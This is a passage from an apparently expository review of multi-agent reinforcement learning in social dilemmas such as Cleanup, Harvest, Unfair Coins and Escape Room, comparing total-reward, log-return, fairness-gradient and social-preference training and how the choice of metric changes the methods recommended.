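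Zero has no logarithm, so this example adds 1 to each payoff from the earlier one. Mutual cooperation now gives 4 each, mutual defection gives 2 each, a lone defector gets 6 and its victim gets 1. The threshold is log(6/4) / log(4/1), or about 0.29. Without logarithms, it would be 2/3, because the defector gains 2 while the victim loses 3. Logarithms lower the threshold because a fall from 4 to 1 is proportionally much larger than a rise from 4 to 6.

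The value of *a* at which mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium depends on the constant added to the payoffs. Adding 10 to each original payoff instead of 1 raises this threshold from 0.29 to about 0.55, although neither choice changes the incentives of selfish agents. Mutual defection can also remain an equilibrium above the threshold. With the payoffs 4, 2, 6 and 1, it does so until *a* exceeds log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63, so agents with *a* = 0.4 would have no reason to leave either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

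### 120 apples against 40

Xu and colleagues used the SocialJax version of Cleanup with seven agents, each with its own neural networks and a limited view of the map. They kept episodes short, at 100 steps, to give agents that start near the orchard an advantage over those that start near the river. Training lasted 300,000 steps, or 3,000 episodes. For the main comparison, they used MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, to train one group on total reward and another on the sum of log returns with *a* = 1.

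The group trained on log returns ended up eating about 120 apples per episode, and all seven agents ate similar amounts. The group trained on total reward levelled off near 40. Only two of its agents harvested apples, while the others cleaned the river or did nothing. Its Gini coefficient was close to 0.8, out of a maximum of about 0.86 for seven agents. An even split between the two harvesters would have given 0.71, so one of them probably took about four-fifths of the apples.

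Training on the sum of log returns tripled the total reward and greatly improved equality and Nash welfare, but it was probably not a Pareto improvement over training on total reward. The two harvesters in the total-reward group shared 40 apples, an average of 20 each, while the seven agents in the log group shared 120, an average of 17. At least one of the two harvesters therefore did as well as or better than a typical agent in the log group.

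When Xu and colleagues varied the level of altruism, *a*, in the log objective, agents with *a* = 0.7 ate the most apples, and the fully altruistic group did worst on both total apples and equality. Agents also ate fewer apples at *a* = 0.2, which Xu and colleagues think happened because they were less willing to coordinate on cleaning. A second algorithm did best at *a* = 0.5, but its training was so unstable that Xu and colleagues consider those results hard to interpret.

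### How training on the total can produce a lower total

The group trained on log returns reached 120 apples, so the group trained on total reward finished at least 80 short of the maximum, and that group's policy is not guaranteed to be Pareto efficient. Xu and colleagues' result is evidence about what the learning algorithm found, but it doesn't show what the best policy for total reward would look like.

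The likely cause is the credit assignment problem. Under total reward, each agent's update contains the sum A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ. When an agent steps towards the orchard, its own return may change noticeably, but most of the other terms reflect what other agents did at the same time. An agent that stands idle while two others pick apples gets the same reward as the pickers, so it may learn to stay idle.

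Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024), in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, analyse the noise this adds. The variance of an agent's gradient estimate depends on the variances of all the advantage estimates in the sum and on how they vary together. They describe the growth as roughly linear in the number of agents. That is correct if the errors are independent and similar in size, but if they are perfectly correlated, the variance grows with the square of the number. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, use a simpler approximation:

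variance ≈ σ²(own actions) + (N − 1) σ²(others' actions).

If the two kinds of noise are equally large, an agent in a group of seven needs about seven times as much data as a lone agent to estimate its gradient as accurately.

Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from a global reward needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents. Variance can understate the difficulty of learning from a global reward. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) constructs a simple game with two actions per agent in which the variance falls as agents are added, but the chance that a gradient step goes in the right direction falls exponentially.

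Xu and colleagues argue that the log objective helps because dividing by expected returns reduces the weight of other agents' rewards. The division can have this effect only when expected returns are unequal. If they are equal, it shrinks every term by the same factor, and an agent's own reward is as hard to pick out as before. But if an agent expects 2 apples and the others expect 20, its own advantage counts ten times as much as any other agent's. An idle agent that happens to pick an apple therefore gets a clear signal, which matters because the total-reward group had too many idle agents. The update for an agent with a high expected return, by contrast, mostly reflects what happens to agents with low ones. The division also changes the overall size of the updates. Xu and colleagues list a single learning rate for their PPO-type algorithms, so part of the gap may come from a step size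 that suited one objective better.

The success of partial altruism fits the same explanation, because an agent's own return counts for more in its update at *a* = 0.7 than at *a* = 1. The group trained at *a* = 0.7 had more apples and divided them more equally than the group trained on the sum of log returns, so its sum of log returns was probably higher too.

### Longer runs and stronger baselines

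Xu and colleagues trained for only 300,000 steps, while Guo and colleagues trained seven agents on Cleanup for 300 million, with episodes of 1,000 steps. In Guo and colleagues' runs, common-reward training reached a total reward of 970 per episode, or about one apple per step, compared with 0.4 per step for Xu and colleagues' total-reward group. The rates are not directly comparable, because SocialJax adds no new pollution in the first 50 steps of each episode, which is half of a short episode but only a twentieth of a long one. Still, the long runs make it unlikely that total-reward training in Cleanup always gets stuck as badly as it did in the short runs.

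More training did not remove the shortfall, though. Guo and colleagues also trained agents with reward sharing, in which an apple picked by another agent counts for only a fraction of an apple the agent picks itself:

| Weight of another agent's apple | Total reward in Cleanup |
|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 |
| 1 (common reward) | 970 |

The results for weights of 0.5 and 0.75 varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 340 and 410, but the gap between 0.5 and common reward is too large to dismiss. Willis and colleagues also got their highest average total in Cleanup with a weight of 0.5, although the totals for two settings with more sharing were not statistically distinguishable from it.

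Common-reward training had the highest average total in five of the nine SocialJax environments, so it isn't a poor method in general. In one of them, where a token triples when an agent gives it away, it scored 505 and the next-best setting scored 342. Cleanup may be harder because agents have to settle into different jobs. Guo and colleagues attribute common-reward training's low score there to poor credit assignment and "lazy" agents. "Lazy" is misleading under a common reward, because an idle agent has no incentive to slack. It would raise its own training signal by doing something useful, but it hasn't learned what to do.

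In some groups, the agents learn to work but too many do the same job. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained six agents on Cleanup in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*. When every agent learned from the group's average reward, typically four cleaned the river and two picked apples. When each agent's own reward had a weight of 0.2 and the group average 0.8, two of the cleaners became pickers and average reward rose by 33%. Radke and colleagues explain that under full sharing, the cleaners received so much reward from the two pickers that they never learned to pick apples. In SocialJax, agents cleaned similar numbers of river tiles under common reward and under the best level of reward sharing, which is consistent with these results.

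A better algorithm might also narrow the gap, and Xu and colleagues suggest testing total reward with newer methods that update agents one after another. The alpha-fairness study used such methods, and its fairness-trained agents had at most a very small lead in Cleanup, so the threefold difference between 120 and 40 apples is probably not typical. Xu and colleagues tested only this one environment and don't report the number of independent training runs. They also have no proof that their algorithms converge to an equilibrium, and they acknowledge that using the weighted advantages in PPO invalidates the argument that each PPO update improves the policy.

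### Poor learning and unequal division

Even a designer who cares only about total reward has a reason to train on something else, because of the learning problem. If a firm's robots collect more parcels when training gives extra weight to each robot's own deliveries, the firm should train them that way and still evaluate them by the total. Better algorithms or more data could make the extra weight unnecessary.

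Better learning would not answer the objection that total reward ignores who gets the apples. In the two-agent example, (0, 10) is still the best outcome for total reward if swapping places loses an apple. Radke and colleagues' better-performing group had a higher total, but two of its agents still cleaned full time. Their equality score does not show this clearly because it uses rewards after sharing, so full sharing is perfectly equal by definition. If one counts only the apples each agent picks, and assumes that cleaners pick none and pickers all pick the same number, the equality measure is 0.33 with two pickers and 0.67 with four, so better learning reduced inequality but did not remove it.

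For the same reason, the Gini coefficient of 0.8 in Xu and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that maximizing total reward requires such inequality. Some of the agents with no apples were doing nothing, and a group that maximized the total would presumably have put them to work. The experiment also doesn't show how much total reward a group must give up to share equally. Xu and colleagues note that apples grew back too quickly for seven agents to create real scarcity, so an agent could eat more without leaving much less for the others. They propose a harder test with more agents and slower regrowth.

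## A coin game in which equality costs total reward

In the log-return study by Xu and colleagues, apples grew back too quickly for the experiment to show how much total reward a group loses by sharing equally. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, trained agents on Unfair Coins, a smaller game in which equality greatly reduces total reward and the loss can be calculated by hand.

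A green agent and a red agent walk around a room collecting green and red coins. An agent gets 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. In the original version of the game, both colours are equally common, so when each agent takes only its own coins, the total is highest and both agents earn the same. In that version, Guo and colleagues report a total of 164 for agents trained on a common reward and 39 for selfish agents. Nearly all of the 164 came from coins of the collector's own colour. Kim and Sycara changed the odds so that 15 of every 16 coins are green. The total is still highest when each agent takes only its own coins, but the red agent then gets very little.

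### The price of equality per coin

Kim and Sycara do not calculate the game's Pareto frontier. The following calculation is an idealized one that does not come from their paper. It assumes that the agents collect every coin, that green never takes a red coin, and that red takes a fraction *q* of the green ones. Each green coin that red takes costs green 3: the 1 it would have earned and the penalty of 2. The average returns per coin are

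green = (15/16)(1 − 3*q*)

red = 1/16 + 15*q*/16

and they add up to 1 − 15*q*/8.

The total is highest at *q* = 0. Nash welfare is proportional to (1 − 3*q*)(1 + 15*q*), so it is highest at *q* = 2/15, where the derivative of that product, 12 − 90*q*, is zero. The lower of the two returns is highest at *q* = 7/30, where they are equal.

| Objective | *q* | Green | Red | Total | Gini coefficient |
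|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Nash welfare | 2/15 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Lowest return | 7/30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0 |

Full equality reduces total reward by 44%, with green losing 0.66 per coin and red gaining 0.22. For other members of the alpha-fairness family with α above about 0.41, the best outcome gives green 3^(1/α) times as much as red. Below that threshold, the best *q* is 0, as it is for total reward.

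All three outcomes are Pareto-efficient because they maximize a weighted sum of the returns, three times red's plus green's. A green coin adds 1 to this sum whoever collects it (1 if green does, 3 − 2 if red does), and a red coin adds the most, 3, when red collects it. Every *q* from 0 to 1 therefore gives the highest possible sum, and any outcome that maximizes a sum with positive weights is Pareto-efficient, so the Pareto criterion does not rank any of these outcomes above another. This includes *q* = 1, where green gets −1.88 per coin and red gets 1, a lower total than if the agents left every coin on the ground.

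Equality lowers the total reward in this game because of the penalty. If green could give part of its reward to red, each could have 0.5 and the total would not fall. But once red has all the red coins, it can gain only by taking green ones.

### Is the equal outcome fair?

Kim and Sycara treat equal returns as the fair result. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, object to that standard when agents have unequal opportunities. In one of their examples, two prisoners face a prisoner's dilemma, but one has a previous conviction that adds five years to every possible sentence, so that prisoner does worse even if both cooperate fully. A method that penalizes inequality can encourage the worse-off agent to defect to narrow the gap. The objection applies to Unfair Coins, where equality requires red to take almost a quarter of green's coins.

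Demir and colleagues propose locating each agent's reward within its own range, from its worst outcome to its best, before comparing agents. Both prisoners then score 0.67 when they cooperate. But rescaling does not have the same effect in Unfair Coins. Suppose that each agent either sticks to its own colour or goes for every coin, and that the agents split the coins they both want evenly. The returns per coin, with green's first, are:

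| | Red sticks to red coins | Red goes for every coin |
|---|---|---|
| **Green sticks to green coins** | (0.94, 0.06) | (−0.47, 0.53) |
| **Green goes for every coin** | (0.97, −0.03) | (−0.44, 0.44) |

Each agent gains by going for every coin, whatever the other does. When both do so, green loses heavily, but red gets 0.44 instead of the 0.06 it gets when both stick to their own colours. With these odds, Unfair Coins is not a social dilemma in the usual sense, because red does better under mutual selfishness than under mutual cooperation. Moving from selfish play to the highest total raises the total from 0 to 1 but makes red worse off, so it is not a Pareto improvement. The outcome is still unequal after rescaling, since green is 98% of the way up its range and red only 17% when both agents stick to their own colours.

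Under the unequal outcome, red gives up reward it could get by grabbing coins. This is a reason to object to that outcome, but it doesn't establish that equality is worth losing 44% of the total reward.

### How FCGrad resolves a conflict

Kim and Sycara call their method FCGrad, for fair and conflict-aware gradient adjustment. Each agent estimates two quantities, its own expected return V_ind and the group's average V_col, and calculates how its policy's parameters should change to raise each one. Call these two gradients g_ind and g_col. The agent then updates its policy as follows:

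1. It takes the inner product of the two gradients. A negative result means that they conflict, so a small step along either gradient would lower the other objective.
2. If there is no conflict, it follows the weighted sum (1 − β)g_ind + βg_col, where β is a number that the experimenter chooses for each game.
3. If there is a conflict and the agent's own return is no higher than the average, it follows its own gradient after removing the part that would lower the average: g_ind − (g_ind · g_col / ‖g_col‖²) g_col.
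4. If there is a conflict and the agent's own return is above the average, it follows the collective gradient after removing the part that would lower its own return.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, with g_col = (1, 0) and g_ind = (−1, 2). Their inner product is −1, so the gradients conflict. A poorer-than-average agent moves along (0, 2), which raises its own return and, for a very small step, leaves the average unchanged. A richer-than-average agent moves along (0.8, 0.4), which raises the average and leaves its own return unchanged.

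The projection comes from PCGrad, which *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced for training one network on several tasks. PCGrad projects both conflicting gradients and combines the results, while FCGrad uses only one projected gradient, chosen according to the agent's position relative to the average.

### Two theorems that can clash

Kim and Sycara's first theorem states that, with smooth objectives and small enough steps, an FCGrad update never lowers the agent's own return or the group's average. This is weaker than a guarantee of Pareto improvement. If a change in red's policy raises red's return by 1 and lowers green's by 1, the average stays the same, so the update meets both conditions even though green is worse off. During a conflict, the proof also covers only first-order changes. It shows that the protected objective has zero slope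 in the direction of the step, but if the objective is curved, a step of nonzero length can still lower it slightly.

According to the second theorem, the gap between an agent's own return and the average shrinks to zero, so if every agent uses FCGrad, all should end up with equal returns. The theorem requires step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and it assumes that the two gradients will eventually conflict again as long as a gap remains. Kim and Sycara consider this assumption reasonable when agents' interests partly diverge, but they acknowledge that it may fail in practice, partly because β affects what happens between conflicts.

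In Unfair Coins, the two theorems can contradict each other even when conflict recurs. Suppose training has reached *q* = 0, where the total is at its maximum. Equality then requires the total to fall by 44%, which the first theorem rules out. If *q* is the only thing red can change, red's own return always rises with *q* and the average always falls, so the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Projecting one of them leaves a vector of length zero, whereas the proof of the second theorem assumes that the projected gradient keeps some minimum length during conflicts. Red's policy therefore stops changing, and the returns remain at (0.94, 0.06).

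Yu and colleagues recognized that PCGrad can stall like this at a suboptimal point, and *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that with two objectives it stops wherever the gradients are exactly opposed. Yu and colleagues argue that training uses noisy gradient estimates, which are unlikely to be exactly opposed. This noise may be enough to get FCGrad moving again, but any route from *q* = 0 to equality would still have to lower the total. The outcome may therefore depend on where training starts. If the agents start by collecting nothing, both returns can rise together to (0.28, 0.28).

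Equal returns do not imply efficiency either. If green picks up only one in 15 green coins and red takes none of them, both agents earn 0.06 per coin. The total is 78% lower than at (0.28, 0.28), but both outcomes would count as success under the second theorem. A criterion based on the lowest return would favor (0.28, 0.28).

In their alpha-fairness study, Xu and colleagues criticize FCGrad for lacking an equilibrium analysis and being hard to interpret. The criticism is fair because FCGrad is a rule for updating policies. Unlike total reward and Nash welfare, it doesn't give each outcome a score that would let one say which outcome an ideal learner would reach.

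### Results in Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

Kim and Sycara compared FCGrad with six baselines, using four training runs for each. One baseline learns from the group's average reward and another from the agent's own reward. A third adds inequity aversion, which penalizes an agent for differences between its reward and the others'. The "weighted" baseline uses FCGrad's weighted sum at every step, without checking for conflicts. The remaining two are PCGrad and altruistic gradient adjustment (AgA).

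Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, introduced AgA. Its update is

g_col + λ(g_ind + H g_col),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the collective objective. The last term is meant to pull learning towards stable points of that objective and away from unstable ones, and the algorithm chooses the sign of λ accordingly. In their own five-agent Cleanup, AgA reached a total of 105, about 56% more than the next-best method, and its agents also shared rewards more equally. However, Li and colleagues included a term for equality in the collective objective, while Kim and Sycara used the plain average. AgA's weaker results in the newer experiments are therefore not a test of the version that did well in 2024.

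For scoring, Kim and Sycara used the average, geometric mean and lowest return, along with the Gini coefficient and Jain's index. The last of these is

J = (R₁ + … + Rₙ)² / (n(R₁² + … + Rₙ²)).

Jain's fairness index is 1 when all returns are equal and *k*/*n* when *k* agents share everything equally and the rest get nothing. Jain and Chiu, in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, designed it to be independent of the amount of the resource. Like the equality measure, it therefore gives returns of 0.06 each and 0.28 each the same score. With two agents and a positive total, it equals 1/(1 + 4G²), where G is the Gini coefficient, so in Coins it adds no information beyond G.

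The table lists the methods from most to least equal in Coins. Each cell gives the Gini coefficient (lower is more equal), then Jain's index (higher is more equal).

| Method | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCGrad | 0.010 / 0.999 | 0.223 / 0.835 | 0.093 / 0.959 |
| PCGrad | 0.039 / 0.994 | 0.469 / 0.572 | 0.101 / 0.965 |
| Weighted | 0.048 / 0.991 | 0.266 / 0.801 | 0.146 / 0.928 |
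| Inequity aversion | 0.122 / 0.942 | 0.536 / 0.497 | 0.087 / 0.973 |
| AgA | 0.238 / 0.749 | 0.331 / 0.723 | 0.123 / 0.948 |
| Group's average reward | 0.474 / 0.526 | 0.558 / 0.432 | 0.182 / 0.882 |
| Own reward | 0.509 / 0.498 | 0.522 / 0.515 | 0.136 / 0.936 |

In Coins, FCGrad gave the two agents almost identical returns and had the highest minimum return. Training on the average return strongly favoured green. The resulting Gini coefficient was higher than the 0.44 of the idealized calculation, so red probably missed some of its few coins or lost them to green. Selfish training strongly favoured red, as expected from the table of selfish play. Its Gini coefficient was 0.509, which is possible with two agents only if one has a negative return, so green must have ended below zero in at least one run.

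The weighted baseline also came close to equality in Coins, without any projection. Kim and Sycara set β to 0.5 for this game, which gives an agent's own reward three times the weight of the other's. Under the idealized assumptions, red is then indifferent between all values of *q*, because its gain of 1, weighted three times as heavily, offsets green's loss of 3. Red's incentives therefore do not explain why training ended near equality. A slightly higher β would give red an incentive to leave green's coins alone.

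For Cleanup and Harvest, Kim and Sycara gave four agents fixed, unequal starting places. In Cleanup, two start near the waste and two near the orchard. When agents learned from the average reward, one that started near the orchard monopolized the apples while one that started near the waste mostly cleaned. FCGrad's average return was about the same, but its agents had fairly similar returns, and it had the highest geometric mean and the highest minimum return. The projection may explain only part of this result, since the weighted baseline was nearly as equal. FCGrad and the weighted baseline both used β = 0.7, whereas PCGrad gives the two gradients equal weight, which could explain why PCGrad was so much less equal.

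In Harvest, two agents start near the apples and two farther away. FCGrad did best on all three return scores, including the average, so training directly on the average again failed to maximize it. Inequity-averse agents were the most equal by both equality measures, but Kim and Sycara report that these agents performed poorly and learned only a little. Selfish agents also did badly but were more equal than agents trained on the average. Agents that exhaust the orchard can end up with similarly small harvests.

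Second place in Harvest also depends on the fairness measure. FCGrad is ahead of PCGrad on the Gini coefficient but behind it on Jain's index, which squares the returns and so is more sensitive to a single agent far from the others. These gaps are small and come from four runs, so they are weak evidence for either method.

### Why total-reward training did better in this Cleanup

In the log-return study, agents trained on total reward ate a third as many apples as agents trained on the sum of log returns. In Kim and Sycara's Cleanup experiments, agents trained on the average reward matched the best average return. Kim and Sycara did not test log returns, so the two studies compared total reward with different alternatives, but their set-ups also differed in ways that could affect the results.

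| | Log-return study | Kim and Sycara |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 7 | 4 |
| Starting places | random | fixed |
| Steps per episode | 100 | 1,000 |
| Parallel environments | 10 | 64 |
| Learning algorithm | MAPPO | independent PPO |

With four agents, each agent's training signal contains the rewards of three others instead of six, which makes it easier to learn which actions helped. Fixed starting places may also help, because an agent that always begins beside the waste can learn to clean and nothing else, while an agent with a random start has to learn what to do from either end of the map. Fixed starting places also make a permanent and unequal division of labour easier to learn.

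The studies also used very different amounts of data. Kim and Sycara collected 64,000 steps for every round of updates, so the log-return study's entire budget of 300,000 steps would have covered fewer than five of their rounds. More data is probably not the whole explanation, though, because common-reward training still fell well short of partial reward sharing in the much longer runs by Guo and colleagues. Repeating Kim and Sycara's experiment with seven agents, and separately with random starts, would help show which difference matters most.

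## Choosing the same learners by total reward or by Nash welfare

Before researchers report how well a learning method works, they usually try many settings for it and keep the best one. In a game with several agents, the measure they use to pick the best one can decide which method they end up recommending. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed and colleagues made this choice twice. They tuned the same families of learners once by total reward and once by Nash welfare, then retrained each chosen setting from scratch on eight new random seeds. (A seed fixes the random numbers in a training run, so results that hold across many seeds are unlikely to be luck.)

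### Benevolence, social value orientation and inequity aversion

Most of these learners have a social preference, a term in the agent's objective that depends on how the other agents are doing. Let xᵢ measure how well agent *i* has done lately, and let x̄₋ᵢ be the average of this measure over the other agents. The three preferences add the following terms to agent *i*'s reward:

- benevolence: α x̄₋ᵢ
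- social value orientation: α (cos φ · xᵢ + sin φ · x̄₋ᵢ)
- inequity aversion: −(α/(n−1)) Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − (β/(n−1)) Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The weights α and β set the strength of each preference (this α is unrelated to alpha-fairness). A benevolent agent gains reward when the others do better on average. In social value orientation, the angle φ sets how the agent weighs its own outcome against the others'. At 0° the agent cares only about itself, and at 45° it gives both equal weight. An inequity-averse agent loses reward for being behind others (the α term) and for being ahead (the β term), which are simple models of envy and guilt.

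Inequity aversion comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who used it to explain why people in laboratory games often cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, a lone defector gets 5 more than the other agent, so its utility is 5 − 5β. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 with no inequality, so neither gains by defecting alone if β is at least 0.4.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares payoffs from a single round. In a longer game, agents collect rewards at different moments, so an agent that has just eaten an apple would look rich for one step and poor on the next. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running sums, in which older rewards gradually fade:

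xᵢ(t) = γλ xᵢ(t−1) + rᵢ(t),

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly the sum fades. They found that guilt helped in Cleanup, where groups of five guilty agents settled into having two members do most of the cleaning. Envy helped in Harvest, where even one envious agent in five could protect the apples by fining agents that took too many. The fines cost the group a large part of its reward.

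In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave agents a different version of social value orientation. Each agent had a target for the ratio between the others' average reward and its own, expressed as an angle, and lost reward for deviating from it. At 45°, this version penalizes an unequal split, whereas the formula above adds up the outcomes when there are two agents.

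McKee and colleagues also found an early case in which a high total reward hid inequality. In a version of Harvest, populations of pure altruists (90°) had a total reward of 1,553 and an equality score of 0.29, while agents with a target of 45° had 666 and 0.97. When every agent wanted the others to have the reward, most of them helped and a few took nearly all of it. In Cleanup, however, mixed populations with an average angle of 75° did better than pure altruists on both measures, with 1,939 and 0.87 compared with 564 and 0.41.

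### Estimating another agent's reward

All of these preferences require an agent to know how well the others are doing, and earlier studies gave each agent the others' rewards. Mohamed and colleagues wanted agents to do without them. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation. It then applies the same model to the other agents' observations and actions, which it can see during training. An agent that has learned that eating an apple gives a reward of 1 will predict the same reward for another agent that eats one.

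The agent can use these estimates to add the social term to its reward, or it can leave the reward unchanged and use them to adjust how strongly each policy update reinforces its actions. Some learners also have a look-ahead, which adds an estimate of what the other agent will earn from its current position. Without the look-ahead, the learner treats an agent that is cleaning the river as badly off, even when apples are about to grow for it.

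For each learner, Mohamed and colleagues ran every candidate setting on three seeds and scored it by the average result minus the standard deviation, which favours settings that work reliably. Their Nash welfare formula is

NW = exp[ (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + max(R̄ᵢ + c, 0)) ] − 1,

where R̄ᵢ is agent *i*'s return averaged over many episodes and *c* is a constant, 5 in Escape Room and 0 in the other games. Because of the added 1, the score does not fall to zero when one agent gets nothing. The formula also treats every return below −*c* as if it were −*c*, so with *c* = 0 an agent that loses 500 counts the same as one that breaks even.

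### Cleanup with five agents

These are averages over the eight new seeds, with each learner at the setting chosen by total reward:

| Learner in Cleanup | Total reward | Nash welfare | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No social preference | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the policy update | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 178 | 96 |
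| Inequity-averse, estimates in the reward, look-ahead | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

The benevolent agents with access to true rewards gathered the most apples, but they split into eaters and cleaners. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. The inequity-averse agents with estimates and look-ahead gathered about 12% fewer apples, and each ate about a fifth of them. They also shared the cleaning much more evenly, although the two poorest still did 51% of it, compared with 40% under an equal split.

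Neither of these two outcomes Pareto-dominates the other, because the richest benevolent agent had about 510 apples and no inequity-averse agent averaged more than about 350. Switching from selfish to inequity-averse training made every agent better off on average, since the five selfish agents together gathered 248 apples, slightly fewer than the poorest inequity-averse agent gathered alone. The benevolent learner raised the total sixfold over selfish training, but this was not a Pareto improvement, because its poorest agent got nothing while the poorest selfish agent averaged 5 apples.

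Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards interfere with inequity aversion, because an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents given true rewards stopped eating, so tuning led to a weak penalty. But the two inequity-averse learners in the table also differ in the look-ahead, which roughly doubled total reward in Cleanup for the learner with estimates and may explain most of that learner's advantage.

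A separate comparison uses each measure to choose one configuration from all the learners with social preferences. Choosing by total reward gave a learner with social value orientation and true rewards, which gathered 1,405 apples on the new seeds with a Nash welfare of 65. Choosing by Nash welfare gave the inequity-averse learner with look-ahead, which gathered 1,353 apples with a Nash welfare of 270. The difference of 52 apples is well within the uncertainty (the 95% interval for the first figure is ±316), while the difference in Nash welfare is far larger than its own uncertainty. In this case, choosing by Nash welfare greatly improved the division of apples with little or no measurable reduction in the total.

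The configuration picked by total reward was also not the most productive one on the new seeds. It gathered 1,405 apples, while the benevolent learner gathered 1,530. That configuration's learner gathered even more with its Nash-welfare setting, 1,710, but its Nash welfare was slightly lower, at 61 against 65. For this learner, choosing by either measure therefore gave the setting that later did worse on that measure. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and they show how noisy a choice based on three seeds can be.

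Total reward and Nash welfare agreed on most candidate settings in Cleanup, because groups that gathered few apples scored low on both. The measures diverged above about 1,000 apples, where some settings raised the total further by leaving some agents with very little. Within a single learner, the two measures led to different settings in only 5 of 21 cases. The choice of measure therefore mattered mostly for deciding which learner to recommend.

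### Escape Room

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced Escape Room. In the version Mohamed and colleagues used, each agent chooses at every step to stay put, pull a lever or go to a door. Pulling the lever costs 1. If at least half of the agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and every agent at the door gets 10. With five agents, the highest total is 17, reached when three pull the lever and two go to the door. Selfish agents learn not to pull the lever, and their total stays at about zero.

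Several learners with social preferences reached a total reward of 17, but the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode. Those three got −1 each, and the other two got 10 each. This outcome is Pareto-efficient, but it is not a Pareto improvement on doing nothing, since three agents end up worse off. If the agents took turns, each could leave in two episodes out of five and average 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, which is better than the 0 they get by doing nothing. Total reward is 17 with or without turns, but Nash welfare, with 5 added to each return, is 6.96 for fixed roles and 8.4 for perfect turn-taking, compared with 5 for doing nothing.

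To encourage turn-taking, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a ledger, a running average of every agent's estimated return over past episodes. An agent that had been ahead of the others got a reduced reward for further gains. They turned the ledger on only after agents had begun to escape, because using it from the start prevented cooperation from forming. With the ledger, one inequity-averse learner shared the lever on all eight seeds. Its poorest agent averaged 1.27, Nash welfare rose to 7.50, and total reward fell to 13.1, about three quarters of the maximum.

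The lost quarter comes from poor coordination. Each agent pulled the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If five agents choose independently, exactly three pull with probability

10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² ≈ 0.18,

which matches the observed share. When too few pull, the door stays shut, and when too many pull, the extra agents pay for nothing. In a smaller test with another learner, replacing the private ledgers with one shared record of true returns did not help. The agents still had no way to agree on whose turn it was.

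The ledger's outcome is Pareto-dominated, since coordinated turns could give each agent about 0.8 more. Nash welfare still ranks this outcome above fixed roles, which are efficient. The ranking depends on the constant added to each return. With 15 instead of 5, fixed roles would score 17.7 and the ledger at most 17.6. Someone who uses Nash welfare in a game with losses therefore has to justify the constant as well as the formula.

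With seven agents, the choice of ledger strength depended on the measure. Choosing by Nash welfare favored a stronger ledger, which gave 72% of the maximum total reward, over a weaker one that gave a higher total but left the poorest agent with a loss.

### Commons Harvest

In Commons Harvest with seven agents, choosing by Nash welfare favoured learners with equal but low production. The table compares three learners that add estimates to their reward. Each cell gives total reward, Nash welfare and the lowest return.

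| Learner in Commons Harvest | Chosen by total reward | Chosen by Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity-averse, look-ahead | 271 / 15 / 0.3 | 209 / 30 / 27 |
| Social value orientation | 280 / 19 / 3.5 | 214 / 30 / 27 |
| Benevolent | −1,604 / 15 / −522 | 214 / 31 / 28 |

Selfish agents, which have no social preference, had a total reward of 211, a Nash welfare of 30 and a lowest return of 28. The settings chosen by Nash welfare therefore did about as well as selfish agents. Mohamed and colleagues call this the failure mode of the metric.

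Someone who cares about the poorest agent could still reasonably choose by Nash welfare and accept the lower total. In the first two rows, choosing by total reward added about 60 to 70 apples but left that agent with almost none. But a high Nash welfare is not a sign that agents have learned to spare the apples. A control learner that ignored the other agents and only rescaled its own reward had the highest Nash welfare, 42, with a total of 302. Even its poorest agent, with 31, got more than the average agent under the Nash-welfare settings in the table.

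Choosing by total reward did worse in the third row. The benevolent setting looked good on the tuning seeds, but its total reward averaged −1,604 on the new ones, with a 95% interval of ±4,721, probably because agents in one or two runs kept fining each other. Its Nash welfare was still 15, the same as the inequity-averse learner's, whose total was 271, because the formula counts every loss as zero. The losses are obvious from the lowest return, which was −522.

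The highest totals in this game came from learners with true rewards. One of them, a benevolent learner, gathered 657 apples, but a single agent took about 560 of them. The learner's Nash welfare was 6, far below that of selfish agents.

### Apples worth two points

In the experiments above, an apple was worth 1 to every agent. Mohamed and colleagues also ran Cleanup with two of the five agents earning 2 per apple. In this version, an agent that estimates others' rewards by assuming their apples are worth the same as its own gets some of them wrong.

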